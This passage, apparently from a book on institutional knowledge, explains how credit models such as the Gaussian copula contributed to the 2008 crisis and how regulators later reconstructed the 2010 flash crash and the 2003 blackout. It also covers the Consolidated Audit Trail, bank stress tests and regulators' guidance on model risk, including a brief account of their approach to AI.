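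These points explain much of why the EPA has made so few decisions, but they explain less well why it knew so little about the chemicals. The basic data missing in 1998 concerned simpler questions, such as whether a chemical irritates the skin or kills fish, which do not take a twenty-year study to answer. European companies supplied data on thousands of chemicals once they had to do so to stay in business. The European Union set deadlines years ahead, so it did not have to choose between leaving chemicals on sale indefinitely and removing them overnight. Hard judgements about risk remained difficult after the burden of proof shifted to companies, and Europe has also been slow to make them.

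The medicines review also looks more successful partly because the FDA could close a case without finding out whether the drug worked. If a company had no good study, its drug failed the review. The EPA, by contrast, had to establish what a chemical did and then justify its rule in court. If the FDA had needed to prove that each of the 1,051 rejected products was useless, it would probably have finished far fewer cases by 1984.

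## Credit models before and after the 2008 financial crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold investors trillions of dollars of securities backed by pools of loans. Banks and credit rating agencies judged these securities with risk models, which estimate financial losses mathematically. The banks and agencies had far more data than the EPA had on most industrial chemicals, but they were partly guessing at one crucial figure, how likely the loans were to default together. When American house prices fell, many securities with the highest rating lost much of their value, and governments had to rescue several large financial companies.

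### A pool of loans cut into slices

A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a set of claims on a pool of loans or bonds. The bank that creates it sells the claims in slices, and losses fall on the slices in a fixed order. In a pool of $100 million of loans, the bottom slice might bear the first $5 million of losses, the middle slice the next $15 million, and the top slice the rest. If the pool lost $12 million, investors in the bottom slice would lose all their money, those in the middle slice would lose $7 million, and those in the top slice would lose nothing. The lower slices pay more interest because they are riskier.

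A bank can make a fairly safe security out of risky loans this way, as long as the loans do not go bad together. If thousands of borrowers each have a 5% chance of defaulting this year, and their defaults are unrelated, close to 5% will default and the top slice is extremely safe. But a recession hurts many borrowers at once, so the value of the top slice depends mostly on how closely the defaults are linked, which is called their correlation.

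### The Gaussian copula

Banks and rating agencies usually handled correlation with a family of risk models called Gaussian copulas. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the family to Oldrich Vasicek, a mathematician who developed the first version between 1987 and 1991. Vasicek had almost no data on how companies' defaults were linked, so he assumed the bell-shaped normal distribution, the most familiar one in statistics.

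In the simplest version, each borrower has a score for financial health, made up of two random parts:

score = √ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·e

M is a factor that all the borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and e is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one). The correlation, ρ, lies between zero and one and sets how much the shared factor matters. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold. For a fraction p of borrowers to default on average, the threshold must be Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

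For any given M, only luck separates the borrowers, so in a very large pool the share that defaults is:

default rate = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·M) / √(1−ρ))

Suppose p is 5%, so the threshold is −1.645, and the economy has a one-in-100 bad year, so M is −2.33. If ρ is 0.1, the expression inside the outer brackets is −0.96, and about 17% of the loans default. If ρ is 0.3, it is −0.44, and about 33% default. If lenders recover nothing from the defaulted loans, the top slice has no losses in the first case and loses $13 million in the second.

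| Correlation (ρ) | Default rate in an average year (M = 0) | Default rate in a one-in-100 bad year | Chance that losses reach the top slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 17% | 1 in 270 |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 33% | 1 in 23 |

The higher correlation makes the top slice more than ten times as likely to suffer a loss, but it also makes an average year look better. A bank that has seen only good years therefore can't easily tell that it has underestimated the correlation.

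The result also depends on how much creditors recover. Before the crisis, traders conventionally assumed that creditors would get back 40% of what a defaulting company owed. At that recovery rate, a pool with a 33% default rate loses just under 20%, and the top slice narrowly avoids a loss. But creditors tend to recover less in bad years, when many of them are trying to sell the same kinds of assets.

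### Did the formula cause the crash?

In *Recipe for Disaster*, a widely read *Wired* article, Salmon (2009) blamed the crash on David X. Li's version of the formula. Vasicek's version covered only whether a borrower would default within a given period, and Li extended it to cover when. He borrowed the method from actuaries, who had used it to price pensions for married couples because the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying.

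Salmon argued that Li had reduced the links among thousands of loans to a single number. Users estimated that number with data from a period when house prices were rising, and senior managers trusted it without understanding the mathematics. Banks had asked Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, about Li's formula, and he had warned them that it was not suitable for managing risk or valuing securities.

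Donald MacKenzie, one of the sociologists who argued that people could forget how to make nuclear weapons, studied the formula with Taylor Spears by interviewing 114 people in or around the market. Twenty-nine of the interviews took place before the crisis began in the summer of 2007, so hindsight could not have affected them. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports opinions of the formula from five modellers interviewed before the crisis. Four were critical, including three who had helped to develop it.

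Their main complaint was that the formula did not fit market prices without adjustment. Correlation is supposed to be a property of the pool, so one value should account for the prices of all its slices. In practice, traders needed a higher value for the safest slice than for the middle ones. In May 2005, after a rating agency downgraded General Motors and Ford, prices moved so far that on some days no correlation value could reproduce them. Several hedge funds and some banks lost large sums, but the banks kept using the formula.

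One reason was that it helped traders at different firms deal with each other. Two traders could agree on a correlation in the evening and use it to work out a fair price the next morning, even if the market had moved overnight.

Profits and bonuses were a stronger reason. If a trader sold a ten-year deal for 100 and the bank valued it at 95, the trader wanted the bank to record the profit of five immediately so that it would count towards that year's bonus. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, auditors became stricter about recording future profits early. They wanted the valuation to be based on observable market prices or figures, and the bank to have protected itself against price changes. A correlation calculated from market prices with the standard formula satisfied them, partly because everyone else used the same formula. One modeller said that a risk model's most important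 role in an investment bank was as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

A bank with a better risk model might have lost money by using it, because trades based on it could show losses for years while other banks set prices with the standard formula. The model's inventor might have left the bank before events proved the model right. J.P. Morgan's modellers developed the version of the formula that became standard, but the bank adopted it for its own valuations only a year later, because everyone else had.

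These modellers understood the formula's faults well, so better teaching would not have solved the problem. Their part of the business, mostly CDOs based on companies' debts, did not bring down the banks. A loss of about a billion dollars there was serious but survivable, whereas MacKenzie and Spears estimate that it took a loss of $20 billion to $50 billion to destroy a global bank. Losses that large came from CDOs based on mortgages.

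### The mortgages and the repackaged slices

In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated the losses from the crisis at $1.4 trillion. MacKenzie's *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011) reports that the largest category, $290 billion, was in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) whose pools contained slices of other securities, usually mortgage securities. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes more than $200 billion of financial institutions' write-downs to these CDOs. Citigroup lost $34 billion on them and the insurer AIG $33 billion.

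To make these products, banks first pooled mortgages and sold slices of the pool. Then they bought middle slices from many such pools, put them into a new pool, and sliced that. Each of the three main rating agencies had one group that rated mortgage securities and another that rated CDOs. The CDO group accepted the mortgage group's ratings and analysed the new pool much as if it contained corporate debt. In 2001, Standard & Poor's began using a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same kind, as it did for companies in the same industry.

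The formula can show why that was dangerous. Suppose there are 100 mortgage pools like the one in the example, each with a correlation of 0.1 between its loans. A bank buys from each pool the slice that bears losses between 10% and 15%, and packages these slices into a new CDO. Each pool is large enough that the borrowers' individual luck averages out, so only the shared factor determines whether its slice fails. If the same factor affects every pool, none of the slices loses anything in an average year. In the one-in-100 bad year, every pool loses 17%, which wipes out all 100 slices and therefore the entire new CDO, including its supposedly safest slice.

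Real mortgage pools came from different lenders and regions, so their performance would not have matched perfectly. But even a weak correlation between individual mortgages can produce a strong correlation between slices of mortgage pools. Seeing this required combining what the mortgage specialists knew about the loans with what the CDO specialists knew about correlation, and the agencies had assigned that job to no one. MacKenzie calls the repackaged product "a kind of epistemic orphan" because neither group treated it as central to its work.

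As CDO builders bought the middle mortgage slices for repackaging, they also displaced the traditional buyers, who had often examined the underlying mortgages carefully. The new buyers relied on ratings. In 2009, MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed these CDOs which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare because the firm had none of its own.

Bringing the two groups together might not have been enough. Securities based on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, had existed only since the 1990s. The default records covered years of almost continuously rising house prices and one mild recession, so nobody had seen how the securities would behave in a national housing slump. Goldman Sachs, however, estimated the danger from current market prices instead of past defaults, and began leaving the subprime market in late 2006. MacKenzie and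 Spears suggest that this may partly explain why the bank came through the crisis almost unscathed, though lawsuits prevented them from interviewing the people involved.

The agencies' methods also changed the securities that banks produced. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, and anyone could download Standard & Poor's rating software. Two interviewees described using computer programs to find the highest-paying pools of assets that would still earn top ratings for large slices. Investors usually consider higher-paying assets riskier, so these programs were in effect searching for risks that the rating software missed.

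MacKenzie and Spears conclude that Salmon was wrong to focus on Li. The agencies had only partly adopted Li's extension by the time of the crisis, and they set the correlations for mortgage securities largely by judgement. The same formula with a much higher correlation would have shown that the repackaged slices were dangerous. Salmon's warning that people relied too heavily on one uncertain number was better founded. The formula made it easy to produce a precise rating from a poor estimate, and the people paid to create the securities had little reason to question it.

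Banks kept using the formula for CDOs after the crisis, but modellers changed it to assume that creditors recover less when the economy is bad. International rules on bank capital also use a version of the formula, with the shared factor set to a year so bad that it is expected only once in 1,000 years.

### Finding out who was exposed to Lehman Brothers

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Regulators and investors urgently needed to know who would lose money, but nobody had a complete list. Lehman was a party to more than 900,000 derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company defaults. Most were private deals between two firms, and each firm kept its own records. Lehman was also made up of thousands of legally separate companies, and its trading partners recorded them under various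 names and codes, so even a single bank could struggle to add up what the whole group owed it.

Rumours put the insurance that investors had sold against a Lehman default at an alarming $400 billion. When the sellers settled these contracts in October, only about $5 billion changed hands, because many firms had both bought and sold the insurance and their positions largely cancelled out. Other exposures were real but unexpected. The Reserve Primary Fund, which investors had treated as almost as safe as a bank account, held $785 million of Lehman's debt, and its losses set off withdrawals from similar funds.

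This was a problem of scattered knowledge, so governments could address it by making firms report. In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that firms should report their private derivatives to central databases. Reporting began in the United States at the end of 2012 and in the European Union in 2014. Regulators also created the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for each separate company, so that computers could match the reports. More than two million organisations have obtained one, and since 2017 the system has recorded which companies own which. The codes help only if firms keep their details current, and many let their registrations lapse.

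The first American data were close to unusable. In 2012 J.P. Morgan lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives through a trader known as the London Whale for the size of his positions. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a commissioner at the agency that collected the new reports, admitted that its staff could not find those positions in the data. Firms had reported the same things in different formats, so no one could read the records together even though they were all in one place.

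Another test came in 2021, when the investment firm Archegos collapsed and cost its banks more than $10 billion. It had used derivatives with several banks to make huge bets on a few companies' shares, and each bank could see only its own part. American rules did not yet require firms to report that kind of derivative, although Congress had ordered such reporting in 2010. European regulators later used the reports they did have to show how quickly Archegos's positions had grown, but the reports had not produced a warning in time. Regulators still use both the codes and the reports, and American regulators have since built a database of stock trades on the same principle.

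### Stress tests

Regulators also began to test whether banks could survive another crisis. In a stress test, the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession, estimates how much each large bank would lose in it, and checks how much capital would be left. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. This resembles choosing a bad value for the shared factor and estimating the resulting losses. Regulators do not need to agree on how likely the recession is, but they still have to estimate how borrowers would behave in it.

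The first test, in 2009, found that ten of the 19 largest American banks needed a combined total of about $75 billion more capital. It gave investors figures for individual banks when they distrusted all the banks. Large banks later came through the 2020 pandemic without a crisis, but governments were also giving households and companies enormous support, so this doesn't show how the banks would have fared without it.

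A stress test can miss a danger that its scenarios leave out. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew their money. The bank had recently grown large enough to need a stress test but had not yet undergone one. The test would probably have missed the problem anyway, because the Federal Reserve's severe scenarios at the time assumed falling interest rates.

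In the June 2026 stress test, the largest banks' combined capital fell less than in any year since the Federal Reserve reformed the tests in 2020, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). The banks may have been safer, or the hypothetical recession in the test may have hurt them less. The Federal Reserve left their capital requirements unchanged while it considered reforms.

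The Federal Reserve adopted those reforms in September by six votes to one, according to Campbell (2026), *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. It will ask the public each year to comment on its scenarios and on important changes to its risk models. From 2028 it will also base each bank's requirement on the average of two years' results. The Federal Reserve expects this to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍's article on a Chinese financial news site, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Michael Barr, who voted against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient.

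With averaging, a bank's requirement doesn't fully reflect a recent increase in risk. If a bank takes on riskier loans and its test result would raise its requirement from 3% to 5%, averaging raises it only to 4%. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) argues that averaging makes the requirements less volatile without making the banks less fragile. The Federal Reserve argues that banks can plan better if their requirements do not jump from year to year.

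The value of openness is harder to judge. Banking groups sued in 2024 for more say in the Federal Reserve's stress tests, and argue that public comment will make the tests more accurate. Outsiders may well find errors in the Fed's risk models. But the rating agencies were also open about their methods, and CDO builders used that openness to look for weaknesses. The danger is smaller with banks, because a bank cannot rearrange its whole loan book as easily as a CDO builder could choose a pool, but banks will still learn more about which risks the tests do not count.

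### Rules for checking risk models

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on how banks should check their risk models. Banks were to keep a list of their models, have people other than the developers examine the reasoning behind them, and compare their predictions with outcomes. A reviewer following this guidance could have asked where the correlation of 0.3 came from, but rating agencies had made that estimate, and the guidance did not cover them.

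J.P. Morgan's 2012 losses suggest that formal reviews can miss basic errors. That January, the bank's model review group approved a new risk model for the portfolio of the trader known as the London Whale. The model roughly halved the portfolio's reported risk. The bank later found that staff had been running it on spreadsheets, partly by copying and pasting, and that one calculation divided by a sum instead of an average. One failure doesn't show how many other errors such reviews caught, and banks rarely publicise the losses they avoid.

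Regulators replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. The new version, set out in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the principles of testing a risk model's reasoning and comparing its results with outcomes. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. KPMG (2026) notes that they can still act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

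The new guidance covers older kinds of AI, such as statistical systems that score loan applications. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself, because the regulators consider both new and fast-changing. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general duties still require them to manage the risks of these systems. The regulators promised to ask for information about how banks use them, and by June 2026 examiners were raising the subject in routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

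In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, which it now calls "super intelligence", following a presidential order. The OCC (2026) suggests that banks judge a system's danger by what it is allowed to do, how closely people supervise it, and what would happen if it failed. A simple program that can move money may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced AI system that only drafts internal documents. Examiners can apply this approach without knowing how the AI works, much as anaesthetists monitor patients without fully understanding how the drugs work.

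The framework is advice for examiners and sets no requirements for banks, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains, so it does not fill the gap in the April guidance. A bank still has a general duty to control the risks of generative AI, but neither document sets a standard for how well it must understand the AI it uses.

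## The 2010 flash crash and the record of every trade

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged for several minutes and then recovered most of the loss in about 15 minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close. A few well-known shares sold for a penny. The information needed to explain this "flash crash" was scattered, as it was for working out who was exposed to Lehman Brothers, but this time most of the records already existed. Regulators took nearly five months to put them together. They then ordered the industry to build a single record of every order to buy or sell shares, called the Consolidated Audit Trail. The industry finished it in 2024, and regulators have been cutting it back since.

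### Minute by minute

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees trading in shares and options, investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The two agencies' staffs published a joint report on 30 September 2010, and Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary. Much of what happened involved one futures contract, the E-mini, which follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors who own many shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall in the whole market.

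Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow had lost about 2.5%, and the value of standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a computer program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*. The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous 12 months, but the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

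High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. From 2:41 they began selling to reduce their holdings. Much of the trading was now among themselves, but the fund's program treated all trading as a sign that the market could absorb more, and sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The E-mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Other traders, who profit from gaps between the prices of futures and shares, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

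At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the only place where E-minis trade, paused trading in them for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to rise.

Many shares kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after extreme price moves, and they stopped offering to buy while staff checked what was happening. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* adds that brokers who normally filled small investors' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges instead. Some of these orders could be matched only with "stub quotes", prices such as a penny or $100,000 that firms posted because they had to quote something. Shares in the consulting company Accenture had cost about $40 earlier in the day. According to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, they sold for a penny at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the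 futures had begun to recover.

By 3 p.m. most prices were back near where they had been. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

### Why the reconstruction took five months

The CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after the crash. Their staff had found no evidence of the mistyped order or hacking that people had suspected, but they could not yet explain the crash.

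Futures trades were easier to investigate because one exchange had a complete record of who had traded. Shares traded on about ten exchanges, on dozens of private trading systems and inside brokers' own firms, and each kept its own records. A broker might split one investor's order among several of them. To follow the order, investigators had to convert the records to a common format and find an identifier they shared. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that some records had no identifier in common, or none detailed enough. Staff had to link those records by hand.

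Firms' clocks did not match either, and could be wrong by a second or more. Investigators of blackouts have faced the same problem. About two billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, an average of 1.7 million a second. If one firm's clock was a second fast, its sales would seem to be a response to a fall in price that they had helped to cause.

In June 2010, before they had an explanation for the crash, regulators began requiring a five-minute pause in trading of a large company's shares if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. Like the alarms on anaesthetic machines, these pauses work without anyone knowing what caused the trouble. They can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 a version of the rule stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it hard for traders to tell what many of the funds were worth.

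### The disputed cause

The official explanation was that a program that ignored price had made a large sale in a market already short of buyers. CME Group (2010) objected that the 75,000 contracts sold were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day, and less than 9% of the volume while the fund was selling. It called the fund's orders genuine attempts to reduce risk and said its own markets had functioned properly.

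The company was defending its market and a type of customer it depends on. The 1.3% figure understates the sale's importance, because total volume counts a contract every time fast traders pass it among themselves, while the fund was selling without buying back. No other trader had changed its E-mini position by so much in one day that year. But the timing counts against the official explanation, since the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time prices reached their lowest point and sold the other 40,000 as they recovered. The sale alone was therefore not enough to push prices down, and the shortage of buyers must have mattered a great deal.

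Others gave more weight to the state of the market. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, read the report as showing that there was "no one culprit". In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not set off the crash but had made it worse.

In 2010 hardly anyone discussed manipulation, and one analyst told WatersTechnology that there had been none. In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. On the day of the crash his program kept sell orders worth between $170 million and $200 million in the market, at least a fifth of all visible offers to sell E-minis. He switched it off at about 2:40, shortly before the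 steepest fall. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

The prosecutors had claimed only that he contributed to the crash, and his guilty plea did not establish that he had caused it. He had used the same method on many other days without causing a crash. In 2017, after studying detailed market data, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin judged it highly unlikely that his orders were the cause and found the official explanation consistent with the evidence.

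Sarao's orders had been in the Chicago exchange's records all along, but the official report does not mention him. An outside trader studying the data noticed the pattern and reported it to the CFTC. Even for the part of the crash with the best records, investigators missed large-scale illegal trading, and experts still disagree about how much it mattered. Records that establish the order of events to a fraction of a second still cannot show what prices would have done if the fund or Sarao had stayed out of the market.

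### Linking every order

On 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record of trading, according to its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. It adopted the rule in July 2012. The rule covers shares and options, and firms must report each time they receive an order, pass it on, change it, cancel it or carry it out. It leaves out futures, which the CFTC regulates, so the record would include neither the mutual fund's 75,000 contracts nor Sarao's orders.

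The system links the reports into what the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) calls a daisy chain. Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares, and the broker sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another. The broker reports the original order and both parts, with an identifier for each. Each exchange reports the identifier that came with its part and what it did with that part, such as filling 300 shares and cancelling the rest. A central computer matches the identifiers and gives the chain one number. Regulators get the final version on the fifth day after the trade, once firms have corrected their errors. Regulators no longer need accurate clocks to follow a single order through the market, but they still need them to tell which of two investors acted first.

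Building the audit trail took far longer than explaining the crash. The SEC told the exchanges to design it together and approved their plan in November 2016. They fell behind, and in 2019 they replaced their contractor with FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers. That September the SEC proposed to limit how much of the cost the exchanges could recover from others if the exchanges missed new deadlines, as Markets Media reported. Brokers began reporting in stages in 2020. The exchanges and FINRA declared the trail complete on 15 July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash.

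The trail was useful before then. In December 2022 the SEC said its staff had used it to uncover a scheme in which an employee of a large investment firm tipped off another trader about the firm's upcoming orders. The SEC said the two had made at least $47 million.

### Why it cost more than expected

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was about $249 million, nearly four and a half times as much. The SEC attributes the growth largely to increased trading, which produces more data to store and process. The 2016 plan projected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024. If the two figures count the same things, the volume was more than ten times the projection, and each record cost less than planned. Cloud computing fees stayed close to $135 million a year between 2022 and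 2024, while the volume of data grew by 41%.

Brokers also blamed the way the exchanges ran the project. The exchanges and FINRA controlled the budget, but brokers would bear most of the costs under a funding plan that the SEC approved in 2023. CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023) reports that the brokers' trade association put their share at over 80%. Organizations that can pass costs on to others have less reason to keep them down. In July 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the funding plan, holding that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass their entire share on to brokers and had relied on an outdated cost estimate.

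Regulators have lost little from some of the savings since then. Options trading firms constantly update the prices they offer, and in December 2024 the SEC stopped requiring the system to link these quotes into chains. That change and others, mostly to storage, were on course to save about $30 million in their first year. By November 2025 the exchanges had cut that year's budget to about $188 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, according to PRIA's *SEC Probes Audit Trails*.

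### What regulators have given up

Other cuts removed information that investigators might want. In January 2026 the SEC ended the reporting of customers' names, addresses and birth dates to the trail and ordered those already in it deleted. Each customer still has a code, so staff can see when one person has traded through several brokers. To learn who that person is, they have to ask the brokers through a system that dates from the 1980s.

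The case for this change was mainly about privacy. The trail had been collecting the trading history of nearly everyone who owned American shares, most of whom were not suspected of any wrongdoing. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, a group of regional brokers, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed people to foreign hackers and to government surveillance without a warrant (Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). A lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data strengthened that argument. Removing the names greatly reduces what a thief could learn, while investigators can usually still find the answer, though it takes them somewhat longer.

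The March 2026 decision is harder to defend on those grounds. It lets the exchanges delete data after three years, rather than the six in the original plan. They also no longer have to link orders provisionally by the day after a trade unless the SEC asks. The exchanges estimated that these changes together would save $55 million to $73 million a year. They dropped a larger package, worth up to $90 million, because brokers objected that parts of it would raise brokers' costs.

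Regulators rarely need old trading data, and storing it is expensive. But Sarao was arrested almost five years after the crash, and prosecutors relied on orders he had placed on the day of the crash. The SEC generally has five years to seek a fine. Exchanges must keep their own records for five years, so some evidence would remain, but an investigator who needed four-year-old data would have to join separate records by hand, much as staff did in 2010.

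### Moving the trail into the SEC

On 16 April 2026 the SEC asked the public what it should do with the trail as a whole. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, argued in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the SEC should run the system and pay for it from the money it requests from Congress. Morton (2026), a small investor, asked in *Webform Comments from Christine Morton* for a stronger trail that would report in real time and show which firms made the most errors. In August the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told staff to draft a rule along the lines the brokers wanted, according to a letter Markets Media published.

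The SEC proposed that rule on 20 November. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that it would repeal the 2012 rule and transfer the trail from 29 exchanges and associations to the SEC. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a body it chose. Most of their clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two clocks could differ by a tenth of a second. About 170,000 shares could change hands in that time at the pace of trading on 6 May 2010, but the gap is far smaller than a second or more. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment.

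The proposal would fix one fault in the old arrangement. The agency that uses the trail would also have to find the money for it, and could judge whether the fourth year of data was worth storing. But the trail would then depend on a decision by Congress every year. In the weeks after the crash, few people needed persuading that regulators should be able to see the whole market. By the time the trail was complete, 14 years after the crash, brokers were receiving regular bills for it, and its benefits were mostly faster investigations. To keep the trail ready for the next crash, the SEC would have to justify funding it through years without one, against other needs such as examiners and lawyers, whose work is easier to show in a quiet year.

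## Reconstructing the blackouts of 2003 and 2025

On 14 August 2003 an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. On 28 April 2025 a blackout hit all of mainland Spain and Portugal. As after the flash crash, investigators had to combine records from many companies whose clocks disagreed. But they could use the physics of electricity to simulate what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, which nobody can do reliably for a stock market. In both cases they worked out how the grid had failed, despite gaps in the records. The second blackout also showed that understanding of a grid can go out of date as the grid changes.

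### Why nobody understands a whole grid

North America's power grid had nearly 3,500 utility organisations in 2003, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Each knew its own equipment best. But electricity spreads along every available path, so when one line fails, its load shifts almost instantly to other lines, including those that belong to other companies.

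The equipment connected to a grid also keeps changing. Power stations close, solar farms open, and households buy air conditioners or put solar panels on their roofs. In Spain, neither the national grid operator nor the local network companies could monitor or control most of the rooftop panels.

Both blackouts involved voltage, which is roughly the electrical pressure in the grid. Voltage that is too low can make the grid collapse, and voltage that is too high can damage equipment. Engineers control it mainly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one supplies it, so voltage tends to rise when little power is flowing.

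### The silent alarms in Ohio

FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, relied on software that sounded an alarm when a line failed or a reading left its safe range. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm program stalled while processing an alarm. The control room got no warning, because the system had no alarm for a failure of the alarm program. At 2:41 the computer running the program failed, and a backup automatically took over its work, including the stalled program. The backup failed 13 minutes later.

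The computer support staff restarted the first machine at 3:08. Their checks showed everything running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but they did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked. They did not learn that the alarms were still frozen until an operator told them at 3:42.

Until then the operators had taken the lack of alarms to mean that their lines were fine, even though callers kept reporting problems. At 2:32 a neighbouring company, American Electric Power, rang about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report.

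Between 3:05 and 3:42, three of FirstEnergy's main lines shut down after touching trees that had grown too tall. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated power. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The regional coordinator, which was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy's grid, did not notice the first failure until that evening. Its software for estimating the state of the grid had out-of-date information about another company's line and produced no usable results until 3:41.

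At 4:05:57 a fourth main line disconnected, although it had not touched anything. Its relay, an automatic switch that isolates faulty lines, had responded to heavy flow and low voltage as if they were a short circuit. After that, nobody could have stopped the failure from spreading. Relays on other lines tripped for the same reason, and within about seven minutes the blackout had reached New York and Ontario and shut down more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants.

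### Putting 800 events in order

The two governments set up a joint task force the next day. The American energy department could demand records by law, but in Canada the task force depended on companies' cooperation. The investigators gathered more than 10,000 files and identified more than 800 events, most of which occurred within six minutes. Many recorders were not set to a common clock, so the events were hard to put in order. The investigators published a timeline within a month and an interim report in November.

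A team of about 40 people then simulated the grid as it was that afternoon. They checked the simulation against measurements and used it to test whether steps such as cutting power to some customers would have prevented the cascade. By the final report in April 2004, the simulation covered events up to 4:10:40 p.m. Explanations of later events were still the investigators' best hypotheses, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force warned that it might never be possible to prove them completely.

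The most important finding about understanding, made after the interim report, was that FirstEnergy did not know how vulnerable the voltage around Cleveland and Akron was, because it had not properly studied how its system would cope if several lines or power stations failed. Planners elsewhere had made similar mistakes. Customers' equipment absorbed much more reactive power than the industry's simulations had assumed. With working alarms, the operators would have known which lines they had lost, but not how close the area was to collapse.

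### Binding rules and synchronised sensors

The task force made 46 recommendations and considered making reliability rules binding the most important. At the time, an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Council, wrote the rules but could not enforce them. It also had no effective way to check whether companies had acted on the lessons of earlier blackouts. Congress passed the necessary law in 2005. The first 83 binding standards, including one on trees near power lines, took effect in June 2007, and companies that broke them risked fines of up to $1 million a day.

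The task force also wanted recorders set to satellite time, so that the next investigators would not have to reconcile clocks. One such instrument, the phasor measurement unit, measures voltage and current many times a second and stamps each reading with the exact time. Robertson and Boston describe how three trial units had already helped to explain two blackouts in the western United States in 1996, after which the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency, installed more.

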